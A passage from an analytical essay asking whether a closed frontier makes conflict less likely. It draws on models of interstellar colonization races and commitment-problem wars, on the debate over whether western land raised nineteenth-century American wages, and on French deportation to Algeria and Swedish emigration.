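In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković rejected most of Torres's argument. He thinks that aggression and the urge to hold territory come from natural selection, and that beings that were no longer biological would lose these drives. This part of his reply is not very persuasive, because fear and uncertainty are enough to create a security dilemma. Fearon's account of war, which depends on private information and promises that neither side can guarantee, doesn't require aggressive instincts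 either.

Ćirković's argument about distance is stronger. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours. Messages to nearby stars take years or decades, which would be comparable to the delays ancient empires faced if people lived much longer than they do now. The problems Torres raises become serious only over thousands of light years or more, but those distances also make it hard to attack anyone. After an enormous journey, an invader would face defenders who had local resources and plenty of warning, and who could destroy whatever the invader had come to take. Ćirković also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need at least the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and would take tens of millions of years to work.

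Ćirković and Roy point out that staying on Earth would not remove the danger. People could still change their bodies and minds, build dangerous machines and come to hate each other, and they would be much closer together. Ćirković adds that preventing this would require a repressive government, and that attempts to force people to be alike have caused some of the worst atrocities in history. This is a good objection to giving up on space, but it doesn't show that a settled galaxy would be peaceful.

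His case against wars of plunder also relies on the frontier staying open. He sees no reason to attack a defended star when there are billions of undefended ones. Even if settlers had taken 99 per cent of the galaxy, there would still be plenty left, and after that they could go to other galaxies. In a fully claimed universe, attackers would still face long journeys and prepared defenders, but they could no longer get the same resources more easily somewhere else.

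Ćirković makes an exception for opponents with hugely unequal technology. He thinks such a gap is very unlikely among groups descended from humans, since they would all start from a similar level. Humans facing a superintelligent AI, a case he was not writing about, would probably fall under this exception, and his argument that defenders have the advantage would then apply much less to them.

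## The view that a closed frontier makes a lasting settlement easier

If open land gives rivals something to fight over, running out of it might help them settle. While unclaimed territory remains, an agreement about who owns what can quickly go out of date, because the side that expands faster will soon be strong enough to demand better terms. Once everything has an owner, the sides at least know what they are dividing. If conquest takes more resources than it brings in, both may decide to keep what they have.

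Few writers have defended this argument as a whole. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how colonists would behave in a race across space, and his results give a reason to fear open frontiers. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained why states may fight when the balance of power between them is shifting. Combining their work into a case for closure is an inference, since Hanson did not claim that the end of the race would bring a lasting peace and Powell did not write about space.

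### A race that rewards speed

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. Colonists land at an oasis, use its resources to grow, and then launch "seeds", craft that start new colonies further out. Nobody enforces property rights over an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, colonies choose their own strategies, and colonists have been spreading outwards for a very long time.

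Under these conditions, the colonists at the front are the descendants of whoever moved fastest. A colony that stops to enjoy its star may live very well, but another that kept moving will settle the next star. After enough generations, almost everyone at the front puts speed first, whatever the original colonists wanted.

If colonists at the front launch a hundred seeds from each star and two survive, their numbers double every generation, so they have resources to spare. A rival could pull ahead by launching sooner or flying further between stops, accepting that only one seed in a hundred will survive. The front therefore becomes stable only when each colony leaves one surviving seed on average. All the growth at one star then goes into replacing the seeds lost on the way to the next.

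Even a civilization that can turn matter entirely into energy must use up much of its matter to launch probes at close to the speed of light. According to a formula in Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a civilization that makes half its matter into probes and burns the other half to launch them can send them at about 87 per cent of the speed of light. If it makes only a fifth into probes and burns the rest, they reach 98 per cent. A race might force it to accept 60 per cent fewer probes so that they travel 13 per cent faster.

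As empty oases become scarce behind the front, colonists put more effort into finding out which ones are still free, try to settle poorer ones that they would once have passed over, and stay longer before launching again. But if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they still won't tolerate very slow growth, so some oases stay empty long after the front has passed. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

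Hanson's 1998 model is mainly about waste. Colonists at the very front rarely compete for the same star. Hanson ignores differences in how hard stars are to defend, leaves out treaties between colonies, and never has the wave of colonists reach the end of space. The model therefore explains why colonists might use up much of what an open frontier makes available, but not what happens when the frontier closes.

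Sandberg points out that selection needs many generations. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, colonists might reach everything in a few generations, and competition could produce different strategies. This weakens Hanson's prediction about what colonists will eventually want. It affects the prediction that they will race less strongly, because people who understand what they could gain can decide to hurry without selection.

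### The settled interior

In his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson paid more attention to the region behind the front. He added the assumption that travel between stars takes so many resources that invading even a moderately developed colony would use more than the invader could gain. This is a case of defence dominance, in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it.

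If everyone behind the front kept chasing it, they would leave mostly wreckage and abandoned colonies. But if a few colonists stayed at each star, or even at only a few stars, their descendants would soon fill the region. The race works only weakly against staying, so Hanson thinks some colonists would stay. As the first to arrive, they could hold their stars indefinitely, and their choices would determine for a very long time who lived there.

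Hanson comes closest here to saying that closure brings stability, but much of that stability follows from his assumption that invasion isn't worthwhile. The result is also more a stalemate than a settlement, since nobody has agreed to anything. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort, even though the attacker would not gain its resources. That might not deter an attacker who only wanted its neighbour gone.

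Sandberg, like Ćirković, thinks owners could destroy their resources before an invader took them. Threatening to do this deters an invader only if the invader wants the resources and believes the owner would destroy them.

Hanson expects a more violent zone between the front and the settled interior. Colonists who have fallen behind find most good stars taken, so they devote more resources to fighting and defence, and may attack newly occupied stars whose owners have not had time to prepare. If so, a region would be most dangerous just as its last free territory was disappearing. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years, so he offers this as one possible future among many.

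### Why a declining side may fight now

The most important part of the case for closure is Fearon's commitment problem, in which a rising side cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. Powell showed that several apparently different causes of war work this way, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

In a simple example, two sides share an income of 100 a year and have equal chances of winning a war. Next year, one side's chance will rise to 80 per cent and stay there. War would permanently destroy 10 per cent of the income and give the winner the rest. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 45 a year on average (half of 90). If it waits, its rival can then insist on at least 72 (80 per cent of 90), leaving it with 28 at most.

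The rising side would like to prevent this war, but even offering its rival the whole of this year's income would not be enough. Over twenty years, the declining side would get 100 now and 28 in each of the other nineteen, or 632 in total, while fighting would bring it an average of 900. A promise of 45 a year for ever would solve the problem, but the rising side would do better by breaking it once it had become stronger.

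In general, if one side's chance of winning is due to rise by Δ and war destroys a fraction *d* of the income, two patient sides will fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If the shift is 30 percentage points, they will fight when war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the income. If war would destroy 25 per cent, the declining side would wait, because it could expect 37.5 a year from fighting and as much as 40 from waiting.

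A slower shift is much less dangerous. If the same 30 points moved over twenty years, at 1.5 points a year, the rising side could keep the peace by handing over about 71 per cent of the first year's income and slightly less each year after that. Each payment would compensate the declining side for a small loss of power before the next loss came.

In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell raised the possibility that shifts in power large enough to cause war may be uncommon, because a side that is falling behind can often spend more on arms. This doubt is reasonable for states on Earth but weaker in a race for territory, where the side that arrives second may be unable to catch up.

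The theory also leaves some wars unexplained. It implies that rising states should avoid war, since they gain by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. Stopping shifts in power would therefore remove one motive for war, but probably not all of them.

### What closure would remove and what it would leave

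Galaxies are valuable, and they also give their holders power. Two sides might each hold 10 galaxies, with 80 unclaimed. If a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the claimed galaxies, a side that took all 80 would raise its chance from 50 to 90 per cent. If each side already held 45, with only 10 unclaimed, neither could rise above 55 per cent. By Powell's condition, the first shift could cause a war even if fighting would destroy up to about 29 per cent of the total, but the second could do so only if fighting would destroy less than about 5 per cent. Once every galaxy is claimed, expansion can no longer shift the balance of power.

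This is the best argument for the view that closure helps. It relies on a simple link between territory and strength, but the link is plausible for civilizations with the same technology. However, power can also shift for reasons other than territory.

New technology is an obvious way for the balance of power to change after the frontier closes. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that invention will be nearly finished by then, which seems fair if closure means that every galaxy is occupied. The assumption would not be fair for a treaty that divided the galaxies before anyone left. The parties might include humans and an AI that was still improving quickly, and the treaty would do nothing to stop the balance between them from changing.

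A settlement can also fail because of politics inside one of the parties. Powell considers a ruling faction that may hold on to power more easily after winning a war. For example, the faction might keep 90 per cent of its state's income while in power and 10 per cent when out of it, with an even chance of staying in power under peace and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. If each side is equally likely to win the war, no peaceful division will satisfy both this faction and the other state unless war would destroy at least 24 per cent of the total. The faction would prefer war even though peace would leave both states better off. A closed frontier does not prevent this, and populations that live apart for millions of years will probably go through many changes of government.

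Hidden preparation may be harder to deal with. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that there is no point in starting a military build-up if a rival can see it and would attack before it was finished. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. There would be a lot of uncertainty between distant galaxies, because an observer a million light years away sees what its neighbour was doing a million years ago, and the neighbour may have rearmed since.

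A rising side could try to reassure its rival by limiting its own strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states have created demilitarized zones and abandoned arms programmes for this reason, and asks why they don't always do so. Between galaxies, one likely reason is that nobody could check whether the limits were being kept.

War can also break out without any change in the long-term balance, if striking first gives a large enough advantage. If two sides are dividing an income of 100, war would destroy a tenth of it, and the attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, then each side can expect 54 by attacking, and no division of 100 gives both of them 54. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that decides to wait gives its rival the chance to strike first. Long journeys and early warning should make surprise attacks harder across intergalactic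 distances, though not between neighbours in the same star system.

Even a stable balance can be too expensive to keep. If two equal sides each receive 50 a year and spend 10 of it on arms, each has 40 left. A war that destroyed a tenth of the total would leave the winner with 90 a year and no need to spend on arms. An even chance of winning would therefore be worth 45 a year on average, so both sides would rather fight. President Eisenhower had a similar concern in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

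Hanson himself later described how bad a closed frontier could be in "An Alien War Nightmare", a 2022 blog post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Future*. He imagined civilizations that expand until they meet. An attacker that massed enough force at the border and then advanced at only 2 per cent of the speed of light might take over its neighbour's whole territory before the expansion of the universe separated them. Each civilization would have to prepare for this long before it knew anything about its neighbours. Fear could lead it to tax its interior heavily and send the proceeds to the border, and the two sides might waste most of what they owned without fighting. Where three civilizations met, two could join forces against the third.

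The nightmare requires several conditions, including strong governments, military resources that can move quickly and with little effort, and only a modest advantage for defenders. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumed that defence took little effort and found a settled interior. In his 2022 post, he asked what would happen if it didn't. The case for a peaceful closure therefore depends at least as much on defenders having a large advantage as on the absence of free land.

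### The race to claim what is left

Even if closure brought peace, the period before it could be worse than anything that followed. Suppose a cluster of galaxies worth 20 units of resources would go to whichever of two equal rivals reached it first. With an even chance of winning, each would be willing to spend up to 10 units on the race, so together they could use up as much as the cluster was worth. They could save all of those resources by drawing a border through the cluster beforehand.

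Sandberg examines a race between two groups from the same species that start at the same time and place. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything, because it can send a faster probe to every target the poorer one chooses. The poorer group's best hope is to concentrate on a few targets and keep its choice secret. It may also gamble on probes that will probably fail.

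Both groups seem to have good reason to wait for better technology, because over a billion light years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. But if everyone waits until technology is mature, the richer group wins, so the poorer one is tempted to launch early and in secret. A reader of the LessWrong essay *To reduce astronomical waste* similarly objected that during a wait, rivals with different values would launch first to claim the nearby territory.

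Combining Sandberg and Powell suggests that the danger of war in such a race could be greatest before any probe has left. The first launch might decide who gets nearly all the galaxies, while the last few to be claimed would hardly change the balance between large civilizations. Before that launch, a group that expected to lose would be in the position of Powell's declining side. It would also still share a solar system with its rival, which would be much easier to attack there than across intergalactic space. If colonists instead moved from star to star, as in Hanson's model, the danger would return in each region as it filled.

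Dividing space before the first launch, as Tomasik suggested, could avoid much of this, because rivals calm down once their shares are fixed. The agreement would have to be enforced, perhaps by AI systems built for the purpose. Hanson thinks the opportunity would last only for a limited time. While the home system is still growing quickly, people there can overtake and punish anyone who leaves without permission. Once that growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, nobody at home will be able to reward or threaten them.

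## Did western land relieve workers in the eastern United States?

Nobody can yet observe how an open frontier in space affects the people who stay home, but records from nineteenth-century America partly show how open land affected them. Land reformers hoped free homesteads would raise wages even for workers who stayed in the East, and some supporters expected this to dispel class conflict too, according to Encyclopedia.com's article *Homestead Act*. Historians and economists have argued for decades about whether workers left and whether wages rose. They have paid less attention to whether higher wages prevented class conflict, although the safety-valve thesis depends on that effect.

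The debate became political during the Depression. Danhof noted in *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) that President Franklin Roosevelt and several other politicians and officials had cited the loss of free land as a reason for new economic laws. If the frontier had once protected workers, the government might now have to do so.

### Could a factory worker afford a farm?

Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison (1935, 1936) looked for the workers who had supposedly gone west by searching western newspapers for the names of people who had come from a handful of New England cities. They knew that the census would be a better source, but using it would have meant trying to trace each wage earner "in the haystacks of succeeding enumerations". They found so few urban labourers that they could not detect them as a separate part of the westward movement. *On the 'So-called' Safety Valve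 Theory* (Kobayashi, 1962), a detailed review of the debate, adds that many of the workers who did go failed as settlers.

Murray Kane argued in 1936 that labourers were too poor to save for the move west and did not know how to farm. Even the New York Tribune, which campaigned for free homesteads, had warned in 1857 that few men raised in a city could move to a farm at thirty or forty and quickly succeed.

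Clarence Danhof worked out what a farm required in the 1850s. Using the lower end of his figures, as Kobayashi reports them, a family starting on 40 acres of open prairie might have spent:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Land, at the government's minimum price of $1.25 an acre | $50 |
| Breaking the prairie, at $2.50 an acre | $100 |
| Fence, 320 rods (one mile) at $1 a rod | $320 |
| Basic tools, harness and a wagon | $100 |
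| Horses, pigs and poultry | $150 |
| Living expenses until the first harvest | $100 |
| Wheat seed, at $1 an acre | $40 |
| A log cabin | $25 |
| **Total** | **$885** |

Danhof estimated that starting a farm took at least $1,000, not including the journey west. The journey added little, since the usual emigrant fare from Boston to St Louis was about $13 in 1855. An ordinary labourer earned less than a dollar a day, and Danhof doubted that he could save more than $50 a year. At that rate, saving $1,000 would have taken him twenty years.

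Land was one of the smaller expenses of starting a farm, so making it free helped less than the slogans implied. One settler's budget for a couple with two children, written after the Homestead Act, came to $690 without any payment for land, which was still almost fourteen years of savings.

Danhof's minimum was probably too high. The 31 estimates he collected from people writing at the time ranged from $277 to $12,200. Eleven were below $1,000, although the low ones usually left something out, such as tools or animals. A family could also begin by renting. In four counties of Iowa and Illinois, between 15 and 24 per cent of farmers were tenants. Some labourers saved more than Danhof assumed, and many city workers had grown up on farms or had parents who did.

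The historian Joseph Schafer attacked Goodrich and Davison's method in 1937. He said they were treating the lack of newspaper reports as proof that few workers had gone west, when most people went quietly, with relatives or friends, and no editor would have thought this worth printing. He also objected that they had left out independent craftsmen, many of whom had worked for wages. In several Wisconsin towns, between 25 and 60 per cent of the farmers of 1880 had been labourers or craftsmen thirty years earlier. A Minnesota county history gave the earlier occupations of 335 farmers, of whom 179 had been craftsmen, labourers, farmhands or tenants.

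Goodrich and Davison replied the following year that these men might never have worked in the East. A farmer who had once been a carpenter could have practiced that trade in Wisconsin, or have come straight from Europe. To defend Turner, Schafer needed to find mechanics from Massachusetts who had become farmers in Wisconsin. This was a fair demand, but neither side could meet it with the methods available in the 1930s.

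Fred Shannon thought that most people were moving the other way, from farms to cities. In a 1945 article he called a post-mortem, he argued that cities were an outlet for surplus farm labour. Between 1870 and 1890 the population grew by 63.5 per cent and the industrial workforce doubled, while the farm population grew by only 45 per cent. He also pointed to heavy unemployment in every decade from 1865 to the end of the century. In Massachusetts almost 30 per cent of workers were out of work at some point in 1884 and 1885. At a 1937 meeting he had told defenders of the thesis that their valve stayed shut whenever an explosion threatened and let out a thin stream when the pressure was low.

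This is a serious objection to Turner's picture of workers escaping in hard times, but a weaker one to the idea that land helped workers indirectly. Even if many farm families were moving to the cities while the West was open, more might have come if it had been closed.

### Why it may not matter who moved

Goodrich and Davison accepted this point in 1936. They thought the frontier had been a safety valve for farmers, and they saw no need to doubt that it had tended to raise industrial wages. Danhof did doubt it, because he thought western land could raise eastern pay only to the extent that eastern wage earners joined the migration.

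Danhof's position is hard to defend, because western land could keep eastern wages higher even if no eastern wage earner moved there. Suppose a mill town has 1,000 workers earning $1 a day, and pay would fall to 90 cents if another 100 people came looking for jobs. A hundred young people on nearby farms will inherit no land and can go either to the mill or to Iowa. If they go to Iowa, the mill workers keep their dollar. Each earns 11 per cent more than if the frontier had been closed, though none of them has moved and perhaps none could have afforded to.

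Shannon had told anyone who still believed in the safety valve to "consult the spirit rappers", but Murphy and Zellner (1959) tried to revive the idea in *Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism*. They described the advancing frontier as adding successive "slabs" of resources to the American economy. The effect depended on how many different things people could produce there. The Russian frontier generally added land with fewer productive uses, which helps to explain why open space alone did not make Russian workers prosperous.

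Ellen von Nardroff made a related argument in 1962, and most economists came to accept that western settlement must have kept eastern wages higher than they would otherwise have been, unless the two regions had completely separate markets for both labour and goods. The labour market links the regions if people who went west would otherwise have competed for eastern jobs. The goods market can link them even if nobody changes occupation. Cheap western flour lets a mill worker buy more with the same wages, and western farmers' demand for cloth gives the mill a reason to hire.

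The argument suggests that western land probably raised eastern wages, but gives little indication of how much. Suppose a fraction *s* of the people who would otherwise look for work in the East go west, and immigrants attracted by the higher pay replace a fraction *r* of them. If employers hire *e* per cent fewer workers for each 1 per cent that wages rise, eastern wages will be higher by roughly *s*(1 − *r*)/*e*. When *s* is 10 per cent, nobody replaces the migrants and *e* is 1, wages rise by about 10 per cent. If immigrants replace half of the migrants, the rise falls to 5 per cent. If, in addition, *e* is 4 because employers can easily expand when labour gets cheaper, the rise is little more than 1 per cent.

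Other effects could reduce the gain further. Cheap western grain ruined some eastern farmers, who then had to look for work in the towns. Western farms and railways also drew investment that might have built eastern factories. Danhof observed that eastern industry kept growing rapidly despite this loss of capital, and he thought its high productivity was the main reason it could pay well.

Linked markets are necessary for this relief on other frontiers too. People who leave help those who stay only if the two groups would otherwise have competed for something.

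### Following men from one census to the next

The economist Joseph Ferrie (1997), in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America*, traced 4,938 men from the 1850 census to the 1860 census. Earlier researchers had started with heads of households in 1860 and looked for them in the 1850 census, which gave them too many settled, married men. Ferrie's sample came much closer to the real age structure of the male population, which matters because young men were the most likely to move.

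Ferrie needed a broad definition of the frontier to have enough migrants to study. He included everywhere west of the 90th meridian, which runs through western Illinois, and got similar results with two other definitions. A labourer who moved to San Francisco therefore counted as a frontier migrant even if he never farmed.

About 24 per cent of the men who moved to the frontier had lived in towns or cities in 1850, compared with 33 per cent of the whole sample. Townspeople were therefore less likely than country people to go west, as the critics had said. But labourers from the larger towns and cities made up a bigger share of the migrants than of the sample. Before Ferrie adjusted for how much each man might gain by moving, labourers in general were 2.9 percentage points less likely to go than other workers. Those from places of at least 10,000 people, however, were 2.7 points more likely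 to go than rural craftsmen and white-collar workers, a large difference given that only 7.7 per cent of all the men went.

It also rests on very few people. Only 24 of the 358 migrants in Ferrie's comparison, about one in fifteen, were labourers from places that large. That is enough to refute the claim that eastern labourers never went west, but not to show that large numbers did.

The difference disappears in Ferrie's final model, which accounts for the wealth each man could expect to gain. Expected gains may explain why big-city labourers went, since they did unusually well on the frontier, but there were so few of them that it is hard to be sure. The model also suggests that men responded weakly to the prospect of gain. Expecting an extra 50 percentage points of wealth growth over the decade raised a man's chance of moving by only 1.2 percentage points. An eastern employer who cut wages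 slightly would probably have lost few workers to the frontier.

Ferrie estimated that moving to the frontier raised a man's wealth by about 45 per cent over the decade compared with staying. The men who moved would apparently have built up wealth more slowly than the others wherever they had lived, which fits the idea that the frontier was an outlet for people who were struggling.

However, the 1850 census recorded only real estate. A man who took $200 out of a savings bank and bought a farm would look $200 richer, although he had only changed the form of his savings. The 45 per cent figure may therefore exaggerate the migrants' gains.

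In a smaller sample for the 1860s, both migration and its rewards seem to have fallen. Among men who either stayed in eastern urban areas or moved to a selected group of frontier states, the share who moved dropped from 9.3 per cent in the 1850s to 5.4 per cent in the 1860s. The average migrant's real estate grew by $650 in the 1850s and shrank by $596 in the 1860s, but these averages cover only 20 men in the first decade and 16 in the second. The set of eastern places also differed between the decades, the migrants of the 1860s started out much richer, and the Civil War disrupted travel and work. A decline is plausible, but Ferrie's samples are far too small to measure it.

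Hall and Ruggles (2004), in *Restless in the Midst of Their Prosperity*, had data on many more people but could not follow individuals. They used census samples from 1850 to 2000 to measure the share of Americans in their fifties who lived outside their birth state. Among white people, the share was 41 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1940. In the mid-nineteenth century, more than nine in ten white migrants lived in rural areas, and three quarters of those lived on farms.

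Before 1870, white people who could not read were considerably more likely to have moved than those who could. After that, the least educated became the least likely to move. This suggests that poor people used the early frontier, but the South had unusually many illiterate white people, so some of the pattern may come from southern farmers moving west. Most people move in their twenties or thirties, so the moves recorded in the early censuses had usually happened decades earlier.

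Hall and Ruggles see the later fall in migration as support for Turner's prediction about closure, but they date its start to around the Civil War, about 25 years before census officials stopped drawing a frontier line. If the West was ever a good outlet for the poor, it seems to have become a worse one long before settlers ran out of land. It was also largely an outlet for white people. Slaveholders forced many black Americans to move to new cotton land in the South, and free black people never moved west to farm in large numbers.

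Genealogies of nine American families in the early years of the republic suggest that the middle class, rather than the poor, made the best use of the frontier. Nine families is a small sample, and families with good genealogies may have been more settled than most. This finding and Ferrie's could both be right, because Ferrie studied a later period, when railways had made the journey easier.

In *Individual Level and Farm Level Homesteading Characteristics*, Hauck (2023) points out that most studies of the Homestead Act use county totals, which hide the differences between individual settlers. Hauck combines several sources on individuals to find out who acquired the land. Hall and Ruggles describe later work by Ferrie, which found that people moved up in society far more often in the United States than in England and Wales. The frontier could explain this difference, but so could the rapid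 growth of American industry.

Ferrie's 7.7 per cent allows a rough guess at the effect on wages. If all those men had stayed and competed for eastern jobs, and *e* was 1, wages would have been about 8 per cent lower. If immigrants replaced half of the men who left, the difference would be about 4 per cent. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because these estimates cover only one decade of migration and many of the men would have kept farming in the East. Still, an effect in this range seems more believable than a very large one or none.

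### Did higher wages mean less conflict?

Workers who lived near available land could leave instead of striking. In September 1835 an army captain in Chicago reported that labourers were refusing to work for $1.50 to $2 a day and were going to settle on public land near Milwaukee. But Chicago was then on the edge of settlement, and workers further east did not always see moving west as the answer. The labour historian Philip Foner writes that when someone at a mass meeting of the unemployed in 1857 proposed concentrating entirely on moving west, the workers made him withdraw the proposal.

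If the frontier mainly raised wages, its connection with peace is much less certain. Better-paid workers have less to complain about, but they also have savings that let them strike for longer, and employers who are short of labour find it harder to replace them. Employers might give in sooner for the same reasons, so scarce labour could lead to more strikes, shorter strikes or better offers.

Murphy and Zellner assumed that workers join unions more because of the gap between what they earn and what they hope to earn than because of the wage itself. Under this assumption, free land could make workers either more or less likely to join. Suppose a worker earns $1 a day and thinks he should earn $1.05. If the frontier raises his pay to $1.08, but stories of labourers becoming landowners lead him to expect $1.20, the gap grows from 5 cents to 12 cents, and he becomes more likely to join a union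 even though he earns more.

They also thought that American workers had been fairly peaceful while the frontier was open. Official strike statistics begin only in 1880, so they pointed out that a strike of 100,000 workers in 1872 was exceptionally large for its time. They cited preliminary estimates that probably much less than 1 per cent of workers belonged to a union in the 1880s. These estimates look too low for at least part of the decade, since the Knights of Labor alone had about 700,000 members in 1886. One unusually large strike is also weak evidence of how many small ones there were, or how violent they became.

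After the frontier line had disappeared, union membership grew from under half a million in 1897 to about two million in 1904. This growth does not necessarily show that the safety valve had closed, because settlers were still claiming homesteads in large numbers. These were also mostly prosperous years, when workers could afford union dues and employers needed workers.

The likely size of the wage effect is another reason for doubt. The frontier had probably raised wages by 4 or 8 per cent, and a single pay cut could take away more than that. The railway strikes of 1877 began among Baltimore and Ohio workers whose pay had just fallen by 10 per cent. Those workers were angry about the sudden loss, and they would not have felt grateful for the frontier's effect on their wages because they had never lived in an America without the West.

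That could make closing a frontier more dangerous than never having one. Workers who had not noticed the benefit of free land might notice when it disappeared. But the American frontier closed slowly, which made it a milder test than a sudden closure would be. If free land had been keeping wages 8 per cent higher and that benefit faded over forty years, the loss would have slowed wage growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year, which rising productivity could easily have hidden. Murphy and Zellner looked for a slowdown in national economic growth that might have disappointed workers after the frontier closed, but admitted that the figures were too poor to establish one.

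The frontier might also have reduced conflict by changing what people wanted from politics. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020) measured how long each American county had spent on the frontier between 1790 and 1890, and found that people in counties with a longer frontier history are more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution today. This is partly because individualists were more likely to move to the frontier, and partly because living there made people more individualistic.

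This explains little about Boston or New York, which had stopped being frontier before 1790. But if the workers who went west were the ones who preferred to look after themselves, the safety valve may have left behind those more willing to join a union. Bazzi and colleagues did not test this inference, but it would help explain how western migration and eastern strikes could increase at the same time.

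Their results show that frontier attitudes can outlast free land by more than a century. So people may not demand redistribution soon after a frontier closes, even if the closure leaves some of them worse off. But people who dislike redistribution can still fight over pay, as western miners did.

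## Did settlement and emigration calm other societies?

Most white Americans who went west chose to go. Governments elsewhere have moved people in the hope of preventing unrest, and these schemes are a more direct test of the safety-valve thesis because officials often recorded what they feared and how many people left. Emigration from Europe is another test, since researchers can compare towns that lost many people with towns that lost few.

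### Empire as a remedy for revolution

Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who founded Rhodesia, made the best-known argument for empire as a safety valve. In 1895 he told the journalist W. T. Stead about a meeting of unemployed workers in the East End of London, where the speeches were little more than a cry for bread. Rhodes said the meeting had convinced him that Britain would face civil war unless colonial statesmen found new land for its surplus population and new markets for its factories. Hegel had reasoned similarly. Rhodes's exact words are uncertain, because Lenin, who made the remark famous, took it from a German socialist journal.

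Rhodes's own colony could hardly have prevented a civil war in Britain. In 1911 Southern Rhodesia had about 24,000 white inhabitants, or one for every 1,900 people in the United Kingdom, and many of them had come from South Africa. Older destinations took far more people. Over 400,000 British people sailed for places outside Europe in each year from 1911 to 1913, most of them to Canada, Australia or the United States. Yet Britain had a wave of strikes in those years and lost about 40 million working days to them in 1912, more than in any earlier year on record. Britain avoided civil war, as Rhodes had hoped, but there is little reason to think one was coming. In Rhodesia, the Ndebele and Shona rose against the settlers in 1896 and killed about a tenth of them. The forces that put down the risings killed many more Africans.

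French governments sent away some of the people they feared. In June 1848 the government abolished the National Workshops, a public works scheme for the unemployed, and workers in Paris built barricades. *Empire by Example?* (Delnore, 2015) reports that about 1,500 people died in the fighting and its aftermath, and that the authorities arrested some 12,000. The National Assembly sentenced the prisoners to deportation overseas but expressly ruled out Algeria, which it wanted to keep for farmers and craftsmen who went willingly.

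That September the Assembly voted 50 million francs to settle volunteers in new Algerian farming villages, where each family would get a house, tools, rations and up to 10 hectares (25 acres) of land. The historian Jennifer Sessions describes recruitment propaganda that celebrated the colony's farming prospects. Around 14,000 Parisians left over the next few months. The workshops alone had enrolled more than 100,000 people, so even this scheme could remove only a small part of the workforce that worried the government. Most of the settlers were city workers who knew nothing about farming, and cholera reached the villages in 1849. Within a few years thousands of settlers had died or gone home.

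Meanwhile, pardons and releases had reduced the 12,000 prisoners to 468. Algeria was short of willing colonists, so in 1850 the government changed its mind and shipped about 450 of these men there. They kept following French politics. Sympathetic guards passed them Parisian newspapers, republican colonists collected money for them, and they lit up the fortress where they lived to celebrate the radical novelist Eugène Sue's election win in Paris. Officials worried that the prisoners would spread their politics in the colony. After the emperor pardoned the last of them in 1859, only 68 of the 348 men still in custody after 1852 chose to stay in Algeria.

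After Louis-Napoleon seized power in December 1851, his government sent 6,247 political prisoners to Algeria. By 1856 only about 200 of them had chosen to remain, and the governor closed the last camp that year because no inmates were left (Davis 2002). Deportation had removed most of them for only a few years, much as prison would have done.

Paris had no comparable uprising for more than two decades, but the army's violence in 1848 and the police state that followed explain this better than the departures do. In 1871 the city rose again in the revolt called the Paris Commune. That spring, more than 250 tribes in Algeria, about a third of its population, also revolted against French rule, partly because they were losing land to settlers. The government deported over 4,000 Communards and a group of the Algerian rebels to New Caledonia, a Pacific colony. When the island's Kanak people revolted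 in 1878 over the loss of their land, some of the Communards volunteered to help suppress them.

### Swedish emigration and the unions

Too few people left Paris to show what a large outflow does to the people who stay behind. Sweden lost 1.3 million people between 1860 and 1920, a quarter of its average population over the period. Most went to the United States, drawn partly by free land under the Homestead Act. If emigration reduces conflict by removing discontented people, the places they left should have become calmer.

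In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), the economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz found the opposite. Simply comparing towns would have been unreliable, because a harsh employer might both drive people abroad and crush the local union. Karadja and Prawitz therefore needed a cause of emigration that had no other connection with later politics.

Karadja and Prawitz used frost and distance from a port to isolate the political effect of emigration from Sweden. Exceptional frosts ruined harvests in the 1860s, and in 1869 alone nearly 1 per cent of the population emigrated. Frost by itself was not enough to isolate the effect, because a hungry village might turn to the left even if nobody emigrated. Distance from a port was not enough either, because ports bring trade and new ideas. Karadja and Prawitz therefore combined the two, expecting a bad frost to cause more emigration near Gothenburg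 or Malmö, the ports that handled over 95 per cent of the traffic, than in places where the journey to the ship cost more.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bad frost leads ten extra people per thousand to emigrate from villages near a port but only four per thousand from remote ones. Decades later, the frost-hit villages near the port have five more union members per thousand than similar villages that escaped the frost. Among remote villages, the difference is two. If the frost did the same direct harm in both places, subtracting the remote figures from the port figures cancels out the effect of that harm. This leaves six extra emigrants and three extra union members per thousand, or half an extra union member for each extra emigrant.

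In the 2018 working paper that preceded the article, a growing-season month counts as a frost shock if it had unusually many freezing days for that place. The typical municipality had three such months between 1864 and 1867. These early frosts also predict emigration over the next fifty years, because the first emigrants wrote home and sent tickets to their relatives. At times, up to half of all Swedish emigrants travelled on a ticket someone else had paid for.

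Emigration had no clear effect on the labour movement before 1900, when the movement was still small. It had about 2,300 members nationwide in 1890 and 76,000 in 1900. From then on, a municipality with twice as much emigration had a membership rate about 2.3 percentage points higher, enough to move an average municipality into the top tenth.

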